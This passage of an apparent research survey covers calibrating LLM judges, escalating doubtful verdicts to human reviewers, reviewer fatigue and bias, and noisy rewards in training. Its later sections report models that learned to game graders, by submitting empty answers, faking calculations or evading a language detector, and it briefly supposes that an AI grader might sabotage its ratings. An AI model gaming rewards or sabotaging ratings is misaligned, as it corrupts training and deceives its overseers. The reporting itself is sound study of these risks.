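These tables do not show which rule gives more coverage, because the judges, scores and targets differ. Lin and Dong compare the two types of rule more directly, on question answering with a 15% target. Their average-type rule accepted 46.2% of answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 58.7% on MedMCQA, a set of medical ones. A high-probability rule accepted 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points less, respectively. That rule used the Hoeffding bound, which is usually looser than the exact binomial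 calculation Jung and colleagues use, so the gap would probably be smaller with their calculation.

Most of these experiments involve choosing between two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) states that earlier guarantees for LLM judges covered only pairs, and extends them to longer lists of candidates. The binomial test needs only a verdict, an uncertainty score and a label, so a developer can also use it for a grader that passes or fails single answers.

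### Trying a stronger judge or a search first

A pipeline can send doubtful items to a stronger judge first, as in the pairing of JEV with GPT-6, and escalate to a person only the items that every judge declines. This is called a cascade.

Jung and colleagues calibrate the judges one after another. They set the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set, remove the items it accepts, and set the next judge's threshold on what remains. Each judge must meet the same target error rate. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it meets the target if they all do.

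Dividing δ by the number of judges keeps the overall risk at δ. With three judges and an overall δ of 10%, each test has a δ of 3.3%. At a 5% error target, each judge then needs at least 67 accepted calibration items without an error, compared with 45 for a single judge. Later judges receive only the items that earlier judges did not accept, so a long cascade can run short of labels.

On ChatArena, with a target of at most 20% disagreement with people, the cascade decided 77.6% of the pairs at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 on all of them. GPT-4 alone, judging every pair, missed the target because it agreed with people on only 77.8%. A cascade without GPT-4 decided 68.3% of the pairs at 12.6% of the GPT-4 cost.

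*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found cascades better at saving money than at improving accuracy. Thresholds were chosen on one part of the data and tested on another. On seven datasets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge in its group for 5.6% to 46.8% of the cost. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, a cascade was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the best judge in its group but 3.0 points less accurate than the best judge overall.

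A stronger judge may still lack the necessary facts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets the same judge search the web instead. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, the system retrieves three search results and the judge tries again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the system flags the item for human review.

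In their tests on factual questions, with a 20% target, searching greatly increased coverage:

| Judge | Dataset | Coverage from memory alone | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open | 7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 40% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | 4% | 100% |

These figures are for answers written by one model, Qwen3-8B. Coverage was lower for a larger model's answers, and with a 5% target it was at most 21% on any dataset. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, so the second attempt needs its own threshold.

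For their main results, the researchers also search for the pair of thresholds with the most coverage, although the binomial guarantee applies only to a pair fixed in advance. They report a safer version as well, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of pairs tried. With 1,000 possible values for each threshold there are a million pairs, so a δ of 5% becomes 0.000005%. At a 5% target, a pair would then need at least 328 accepted items without an error, instead of 59. A developer can lower this number by trying only a few values of each threshold.

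### The least a pipeline must escalate

Before calibrating, a developer can check whether the target is realistic. Kotte derives the minimum share of items a pipeline must escalate, however good its uncertainty score is.

Let μ be the grader's error rate on all items, α the target and c the coverage. Accepted items can contribute at most α × c to the total error rate. Escalated items make up a share of 1 − c, and at most all of them are wrong. So

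μ ≤ α × c + (1 − c)

Rearranging gives

escalation rate = 1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the running example, μ is 10% and α is 5%, so the pipeline must escalate at least 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3% of the answers, or 527 of the 10,000. Escalating only 527 would be enough if all 527 verdicts were wrong. The other 473 wrong verdicts would then make up just under 5% of the 9,473 accepted.

Real scores rank verdicts less well. With a score whose AUROC is 0.78, the developer would have to escalate about 27% of the answers to reach 5%, even with unlimited calibration labels. The gap between 5.3% and 27% is how much the developer could gain from a better uncertainty score.

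The same calculation explains some of the low coverage above. With both answer orders combined, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 23.3% of MT-Bench pairs, so a 5% target requires escalating at least 19.3% of them. SCOPE escalated 92.8%, so most of the lost coverage came from poor ranking and the safety margin. The margin has a large effect when few items are accepted.

Kotte recommends first calculating the minimum share of cases that must be escalated to meet the error target. In tests of six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, the average error rate on one set of factual questions was 80.4%. Meeting a 10% error target would have required escalating at least 78.2% of those questions. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, three statistical tests could certify only 51, 72 and 80 combinations at the stricter targets.

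If the grader's error rate is below the target, the formula gives zero or less and the pipeline may not need to escalate anything. The developer still has to estimate that rate from human labels. If 50 of 500 sampled verdicts are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the minimum escalation rate could be from about 2.5% to 8%.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits disagreement with the labels, which can be wrong. If 5% of the verdicts a pipeline accepts disagree with the labels, and 3% of the labels on all accepted items are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. If the labellers tend to make the same mistakes as the grader, calibration will count those mistakes as correct verdicts.

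Some experiments reflect human judgment less closely than the word "guarantee" suggests. The main results of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* use labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. The SCOPE experiments excluded pairs that people rated as ties, so their error rates do not cover answers people found equally good.

The developer must also check which error rate a method limits. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a panel of judges and counts every abstention as free of error. Its bound therefore limits wrong verdicts as a share of all items, including those the panel declined. Tightening the threshold can only reduce this share, so the standard proof applies without the extra term that SCOPE needs. But in the running example, with 500 labels, a 5% limit on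 this share would allow 24 wrong verdicts. The pipeline could accept about 81% of the answers, and 5.9% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong, which is the rate that matters if the accepted answers become training data.

The error rate in one group can also be much higher than the rate over all items. The running example's grader is wrong on 10% of its verdicts overall, but on 4.5% of its passes and 20.6% of its fails. A developer who trains only on passed answers should calibrate on passes alone. The passes already meet a 5% target without any escalation. To meet a 1% target, the developer would have to escalate at least 237 of the 6,600 passes. Passing the high-probability test at that target would require at least 230 accepted passes in the calibration set, even if none of them were errors.

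In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) grouped multiple-choice questions by features such as difficulty and tested a single threshold across all the groups. When the mix of groups shifted moderately, the error rate within a group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

They then gave each group its own threshold and divided δ among the groups. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, two of their three models had no violations in 500 trials. Coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set, one of these two models declined every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

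Separate thresholds also need many more labels. Salem and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 calibration items, but a strict target needs more. If a developer splits a δ of 10% evenly among five groups, each group needs at least 77 accepted items with no errors to meet a 5% target. It therefore makes sense to use separate thresholds only for groups where errors would do the most harm, such as answers about medicine.

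Most of this research doesn't study what happens after the judge abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* notes that "human review" in its experiments means only leaving the item out of the automated evaluation, and Cheng and colleagues treat sending it to a person as optional. The published error rates therefore don't measure the mistakes that reviewers make on the hardest items.

Those mistakes can undo much of the benefit. At SCOPE's threshold in the running example, the pipeline would accept 7,000 automated verdicts, about 330 of them wrong, and send the other 3,000 answers to people. If the reviewers were wrong on 5% of these, they would add 150 errors, bringing the total error rate to 4.8%. If they were wrong on 15%, they would add 450, bringing it to 7.8%, even though the accepted verdicts met the 5% target.

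## Organising the human review

At SCOPE's threshold in the running example, people receive 3,000 answers, and the grader is wrong about 670 of them, or 22%. Review reduces errors only if the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 22% of these answers. Their accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of their accuracy here, because the pipeline sends them the difficult ones.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI grader with crowd workers at checking 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. The grader, which could use a search engine, was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual workers on 75.1%, and a majority vote of workers on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the grader's confidence was 62% or lower, the grader was right on only 60.5%, and the workers' majority on 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for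 those 280 and the grader's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller.

### Measuring reviewer error

A developer can test whether review helps by having reviewers judge a random 200 of the escalated answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Experts then settle only the answers on which reviewer and grader disagree. On a pass-or-fail question, exactly one of them is right about each of these. The answers they agree on don't show which is more accurate, because both are right or both are wrong. If the reviewer is wrong on 15% of the answers and the grader on 22%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 60. The experts will side with the reviewer on about 37 of those and with the grader on about 23. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least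 this favourable to the reviewer would occur about one time in twenty.

This comparison shows who is more accurate, but not how often the reviewer is wrong. To measure this, the developer can mix unmarked known-answer items, whose correct verdicts experts have already settled, into the queue. The set needs more bad items than a random sample would contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of outputs are defective. A sample of 100 then contains two defects, and a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defective outputs in the set, a miss changes it by 2.5 points. The developer then has to reweight the results to match the real mix of good and bad outputs.

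The benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 183 items on which JEV or GPT-6 disagreed with the label. Using the person's verdicts improved GPT-6's accuracy relative to JEV's by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points on two of the tasks.

Double labelling, in which two reviewers judge the same items without seeing each other's verdicts, can be used to estimate reviewers' error rate without an answer key. If each reviewer independently misjudges a share h of pass-or-fail items, they will disagree on a share 2h(1 − h). A disagreement rate of 9.5% therefore suggests that each is wrong 5% of the time. The true error rate may be higher if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes do not show up as disagreement.

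Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

How well people agree depends heavily on the question. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people who applied yes-or-no criteria to exam answers agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, but 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people judged whether a model had held its position or given in, and kappa was 0.395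 on the small set of 30 items they had in common. Most disagreements between people and that paper's LLM judge were about cases where the model partly gave in, which suggests that the boundary between the labels is unclear.

Training does not remove the problem. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) compared six trained reviewers' labels for counselling replies with labels that three experts had agreed on. The reviewers matched the experts 78.8% of the time on average. Reviewers with a similar error rate, about 21%, would hardly improve on the running example's grader.

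### Setting a review budget

In most rounds of the DeepMind study, workers checked about 14 sentences an hour. At that speed, the 3,000 escalated answers would take 214 hours. Adding 120 known-answer items and a second review of 300 answers brings the total to 244 hours. This excludes the cost of preparation. In the counselling study, $4,000 of the $10,528 spent on human evaluation went to calibrating the experts and training the reviewers.

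Graders with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 items. Developers should therefore compare graders by how much review they need to meet the target, as well as by accuracy.

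### When more review catches less

The budget also has to limit how much each person reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. An automated guard scores the actions that a coding agent proposes, such as deleting files, and either lets each one run or escalates it. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, n, and on the reviewer's capacity, C:

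r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action in the first 25. Reliability falls to 60% by the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

If the guard escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer approves them. Turan varied the escalation rate to find the level at which the fewest got through:

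| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at the best rate | Dangerous actions missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation on 125 actions, and no real reviewer took part. Working alone, Turan chose mostly difficult actions, labelled them and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve. That assumption largely explains why the best rate was below 100%, so 64% is not a target for other systems.

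The result also depends on a single reviewer whose attention never recovers. By the same formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without missing anything. Developers can therefore divide the queue among more people, or into shorter sessions if rest restores attention, before escalating fewer actions.

### How people approve in practice

Reviewers may miss most dangerous actions even before they tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

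Anthropic published the study to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so tiredness was not the main problem. They were in the middle of other work when the prompts appeared. A reviewer whose only task is to judge answers may do better, and the developer can check this by including items with known answers.

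Anthropic found that real users approve 97% of an agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the commands in those prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Plans may give people more to object to, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones. For steps that need approval, a developer can ask for one decision about a documented batch instead of hundreds of separate approvals.

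Reviewers' written comments may not reveal that they have stopped paying attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation among people reviewing AI-written code and found signs of it in their approval rates, but not in the language of their comments. A developer should therefore track approval rates and results on known-answer items throughout each session.

### Rare faults

People also miss faults more often when faults are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it, adding votes makes a wrong majority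 more likely.

In the running example, people who reread the 6,600 passed answers to find the 300 bad ones would face an even lower fault rate of 4.5%. Escalating by uncertainty helps because a useful uncertainty score concentrates the grader's mistakes in a smaller queue.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app. One image in three had a known answer, which people learned after judging the image. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did, but they raised more false alarms.

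Asking for probabilities worked better than asking for yes-or-no answers. When 20% of the known-answer items were cancerous, a majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The researchers asked another group for probabilities, and used the known-answer items to correct each person's bias and then the group's. With this method, the miss rate was about 9% and the false-alarm rate about 3%.

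A lopsided queue can also cause the opposite mistake, where reviewers miss more of the common cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were smooth. Exploratory analyses suggest that people expected a more even mix and doubted themselves after a long run of identical answers.

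The difference may arise because the students in the cell experiment knew how rare cancerous cells were, while the galaxy classifiers had to guess the proportions. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the queue may contain more of one kind of item than another, but the cell experiment shows that knowing the proportions can also cause misses. Developers should therefore measure errors on good and bad items separately.

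### What to show the reviewer

Reviewers can work from the output alone or with help from an AI, but some kinds of help make them repeat the grader's mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on the sentences where the grader was least confident. The table shows how often individual workers were right when the grader's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What the workers saw | Grader right | Grader wrong |
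|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results and quotations helped workers when the grader was right without doing harm when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Workers relied too heavily on the grader when they were shown its reasoning along with its verdicts, or its overall verdict with a confidence score. In a later round, combining the grader's confident verdicts with a majority vote of workers who were shown quotations gave the right answer on 91.3% of all the sentences. Some of those workers had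 done the task before, so practice may explain part of the gain.

The benefit did not last. In another round with the same pool of reviewers, who were now more experienced, individual accuracy without help across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than no help. A developer who provides assistance has to keep testing it as reviewers improve.

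People who have already seen a wrong answer do not reliably correct it by doing their own research. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two relevant studies. In one, people read GPT-4's answers and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. In the other, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

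A sensible default is therefore for the reviewer to see the task, the output and the source material, and to record a verdict before seeing the grader's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which committing to an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Blind verdicts also let the developer compare reviewer and grader fairly. If the two differ, the item can go to another reviewer, since showing the first one the grader's verdict would risk over-reliance again.

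### One reviewer or several

A majority vote helps when most reviewers are usually right, as in the DeepMind study, but it needs at least three reviews per item. When accepting a bad answer could do serious harm, the developer can instead require two reviewers to pass each answer. If each reviewer independently misses 5% of bad answers, only 0.25% get past both. But if each also independently fails 5% of good answers, the pair rejects 9.75% of them. The two-reviewer rule therefore suits training data, where losing a good answer does little harm. For a dashboard score, one reviewer is usually enough.

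When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide without seeing their verdicts. *Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a way to check the third reviewer. The researchers mixed ten disputed items with ten on which the first two reviewers had agreed, and did not reveal which were which. They would count the third reviewer's votes on the disputed items only if the votes on the other ten matched the agreed verdicts, and all ten did. Ten matches are weak evidence, because someone who matched such verdicts only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

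Some disputes come from unclear instructions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that agreement was too low for either human or machine labels to train a classifier reliably. It concluded that the instructions must state whether to mark implicit judgments, explicit ones or both. When many disputes concern the same rule, the developer should rewrite it and have people judge the affected items again.

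Experts disagree on other items even when they understand the instructions, and as Lail argues, more labels cannot remove this disagreement. When the labels are used for a score, the developer can report how opinion is divided. It is safer to leave such items out of training data, unless the model is supposed to learn that opinions differ.

### When time runs out

Every escalated item needs a time limit and a default. The default should be no action, so an answer that nobody has reviewed stays out of the training file and an unapproved release waits. With the losses used earlier, 100 for a false accept and 2 for a false reject, leaving an answer out has a lower expected loss than accepting it whenever the chance that it is bad exceeds 2/102, or about 2%. For answers doubtful enough to escalate, the chance will usually be higher than that.

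The default has to be different where waiting is dangerous. If tests show that a hosted model is leaking private data, the pipeline should withdraw it without waiting for a reviewer, because someone can restore it later. The developer should also count expired items separately from rejected ones. A growing number of expired items means the pipeline is escalating more than people can review.

### The case that human review adds little

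On some tasks, LLM graders agree with people as well as people agree with each other. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checking short answers had a kappa of 0.95 with each other, and the LLM grader had kappas of 0.97 and 0.93 with them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between experts and an LLM on annotations of AI agents' work, compared with 92.6% among the experts.

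Adding a person can also make the result worse when the AI is the better grader. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Combining them brought a gain of 0.46 where people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

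The same researchers repeated the analysis with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read the studies and included 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though only a small part of the data allowed the second comparison.

A second check can add little. In Anthropic's test, the classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only six of these. Even developers who require human approval may lack evidence that it improves accuracy. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a system for writing medical reviews that requires five human decisions. They call these trust-building mechanisms and say that nobody has yet tested whether the decisions make the system more or less accurate.

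This is a good argument against asking people to confirm every verdict, but a weaker one against selective escalation, because in most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision on every item. Escalation divides the work between people and AI, and the 2026 analysis found better results where they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory and does not prove that dividing the work caused the better results. The DeepMind study is more direct evidence, since workers who were less accurate overall still improved the result on the items where the grader was unsure.

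A grader that often agrees with people is not necessarily more accurate than they are. *What Users Cannot See* points out that the average of two experts' ratings is less noisy than either rating alone. A grader can therefore match the average better than the experts match each other without being a better judge. Agreement also varies by task. In *BLUEX v2*, the LLM judge agreed with the two people 89.5% and 87.0% of the time, which was less often than the two people agreed with each other.

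Jain and colleagues give further reasons to keep people involved even if graders become more accurate on average. People and graders have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit one may not fool the other. People's values change, and on questions about what people want, their own judgment is the standard. A capable AI grader might deliberately sabotage its ratings. These arguments concern future risks that average accuracy in today's experiments can neither confirm nor rule out. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

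If reviewers are no more accurate than the grader on a type of escalated item, the developer should stop sending them that type and look for better reviewers or a better grader. In the meantime, the pipeline can leave those items out. The reviewers' time is better spent labelling calibration sets and deciding whether to take irreversible steps.

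## Admitting evaluated outputs to training data

Even without a gate before training, the grader in the running example reduces the share of bad answers from 30% of the candidates to 4.5% of the training examples (300 of 6,600). How much the next model improves depends on why the grader passed those 300 bad answers.

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. From 7,000 good answers and 3,000 bad ones, it admits 6,300 good and 300 bad to the training data, so 4.5% of the training set is bad. Suppose the next model learns to write good and bad answers in those same proportions, and the same grader filters its output. If the grader's mistakes are random, the bad share falls to about 0.5%. But the 300 bad answers may share a feature that the grader always misses, such as a convincing invented quotation, and the 700 good answers it failed may share an unusual format. The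 next model then writes only the kinds of answer that pass, so the pass rate is 100%, and 4.5% of the answers remain bad however often the developer repeats the cycle.

### Learning from a noisy reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. These rewards change the model during the run, so there is no finished training file for a person to inspect first.

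Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how many wrong verdicts this kind of training can tolerate. Their answer depends on a number called Youden's index, or J:

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

The false-accept rate is the share of bad answers that pass, and the false-reject rate is the share of good answers that fail. In the running example both are 10%, so J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

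J is also the gap between the average reward for a good answer (0.9 here) and for a bad one (0.1). With 70% good answers, the overall average is 0.66, so a good answer gets 0.24 more than average and a bad one 0.56 less. With a perfect grader, these differences would be 0.30 and 0.70. The grader's errors shrink both by a fifth, but training still pushes the model towards good answers.

If J is zero, as it would be for a grader that passed everything, good and bad answers earn the same reward on average, so the rewards don't steer training toward either. If J is negative, bad answers earn more, and training makes them more common.

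GRPO, a common training method, also divides each difference by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplified model that Rad and colleagues use, the share of bad answers, p, then falls at a speed proportional to

(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

At the start of the running example, this is about 77% of the speed with a perfect grader.

To test the theory, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

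| J | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two graders with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and Rad and colleagues warn that false accepts are especially dangerous. Their formula suggests that the danger depends on how good the model already is. When only 13% of its answers are right, a grader that never passes a bad answer gives few rewards, so σ is small and the model at first learns 2.3 times as fast as it would from a grader that passes 70% of bad answers. When 70% of its answers are right, the formula predicts that the model learns about 1.4 times as fast from the grader with false accepts. A model can also learn to cause false accepts, which is a stronger reason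 to fear them.

Rad and colleagues also argue that noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Their experiment did not settle this, because it stopped after 1,410 training steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. Their theory makes an exception for training that penalises the model for moving far from its original version (a KL penalty). In that case, a lower J means lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

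When mistakes are random and the developer knows their rates, a formula can correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, subtract the false-accept rate from each reward and divide by J. In the running example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1.125 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.1) / 0.8 = −0.125, so good answers earn 1 on average and bad ones earn 0. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO has compared the answers, because the comparison would cancel a correction made earlier.

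A second version needs only the false-reject rate. Cai and colleagues estimate it by having a small language model recheck a random subset of the answers that a fixed rule rejected. Across six mathematics tests, this raised the average score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 31.6% to 33.7%. Using the small model's verdicts directly as rewards gave 27.0%, and did worse than the fixed rule for all four models they trained. The score of one, a Llama model, fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after.

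### Mistakes that a model can learn to produce

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of graders' mistakes in automatically rewarded training. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a mistake occurs than on whether the model can find it and repeat it. Three of the results they compare are:

| The grader's mistakes | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions | 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with correct verdicts |
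| A pass for any answer containing a certain word | 0.6% on arithmetic problems, against 85.6% with correct verdicts |
| Weak unit tests that pass some wrong programs | Rewards inflated by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks only 0.20 points lower than with stronger tests |

The first grader had a J of only 0.2, and the model still learned nearly as much. But Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model collapsed when the grader reversed all its verdicts on 30% of questions. In another study, flipping 10% of verdicts individually, rather than by question, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

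The second result comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. Their checker had the right answers, but they altered it to pass certain wrong ones. They tried two words that guaranteed a pass. One was a stock opening, which the model added to mostly correct work. Accuracy rose and then stalled at 64.3%, because once every answer passed, the rewards no longer distinguished right from wrong. The other word usually appeared when the model pretended to run a calculation and invented the result. Training strengthened this habit, and accuracy collapsed.

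They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was before training, and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases from worse answers led to collapse, while rare ones mostly disappeared. Phrases from better answers tended to cause a plateau, even when they were rare at first.

The false-accept rate before training can therefore be a poor guide to how accurate the models will be afterwards. In a further experiment, the checker passed any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed them to estimate consistently too high or too low.

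False rejects did less damage than false accepts, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese and the other fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

The third result in the table comes from Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which studied mistakes that nobody had planted. Zhang trained two copies of a model on 250 short Python problems. One copy's rewards came from about three tests per problem, and the other's came from a stricter set of about 105. The weak tests passed many programs that the stricter ones failed, and about 48% of these programs were actually wrong. Yet the two copies did almost equally well on new problems.

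The wrong programs look like honest attempts with many different bugs, which gave the model no single trick to learn. They received as large a share of the rewards in the first steps of training as they did later. Zhang limits the finding to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs, so larger models might still learn to exploit such tests.

Zhang also found a low-compute way to locate the weak tests before training. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each problem, and the developer counts those that pass the original tests but fail the stricter ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false accepts that training later rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of those false accepts.

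LLM judges are easier to exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. In another, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The grader in the running example is 90% accurate, which falls between those levels.

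### Models trained on their own output

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested what happens when a model repeatedly trains on programs it has written. In each of five rounds, the model wrote a pool of programs, a filter selected 5,000, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

Some filters didn't depend on the model, such as one that kept programs that compiled and another that applied fixed rules on length and repetition. Others relied on the model, keeping either the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model or the quarter that it scored highest. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. For each of the two types of filter, it gives the variant with the highest final share.

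| Model | Before | No filter | Independent filter | Model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below its starting point, whatever the filter. In the clearest failure of self-scoring, the scores the model gave its own programs rose while its accuracy fell. The filter always kept the top quarter, so the number of accepted programs did not change, but the scores became less and less useful for choosing which programs to keep. Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives all its outputs the same score, filtering by that score is equivalent to not filtering.

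They conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model. Their results only partly support this, because self-scoring gave the best final result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. Two models did best without any filter on a second set of tasks.

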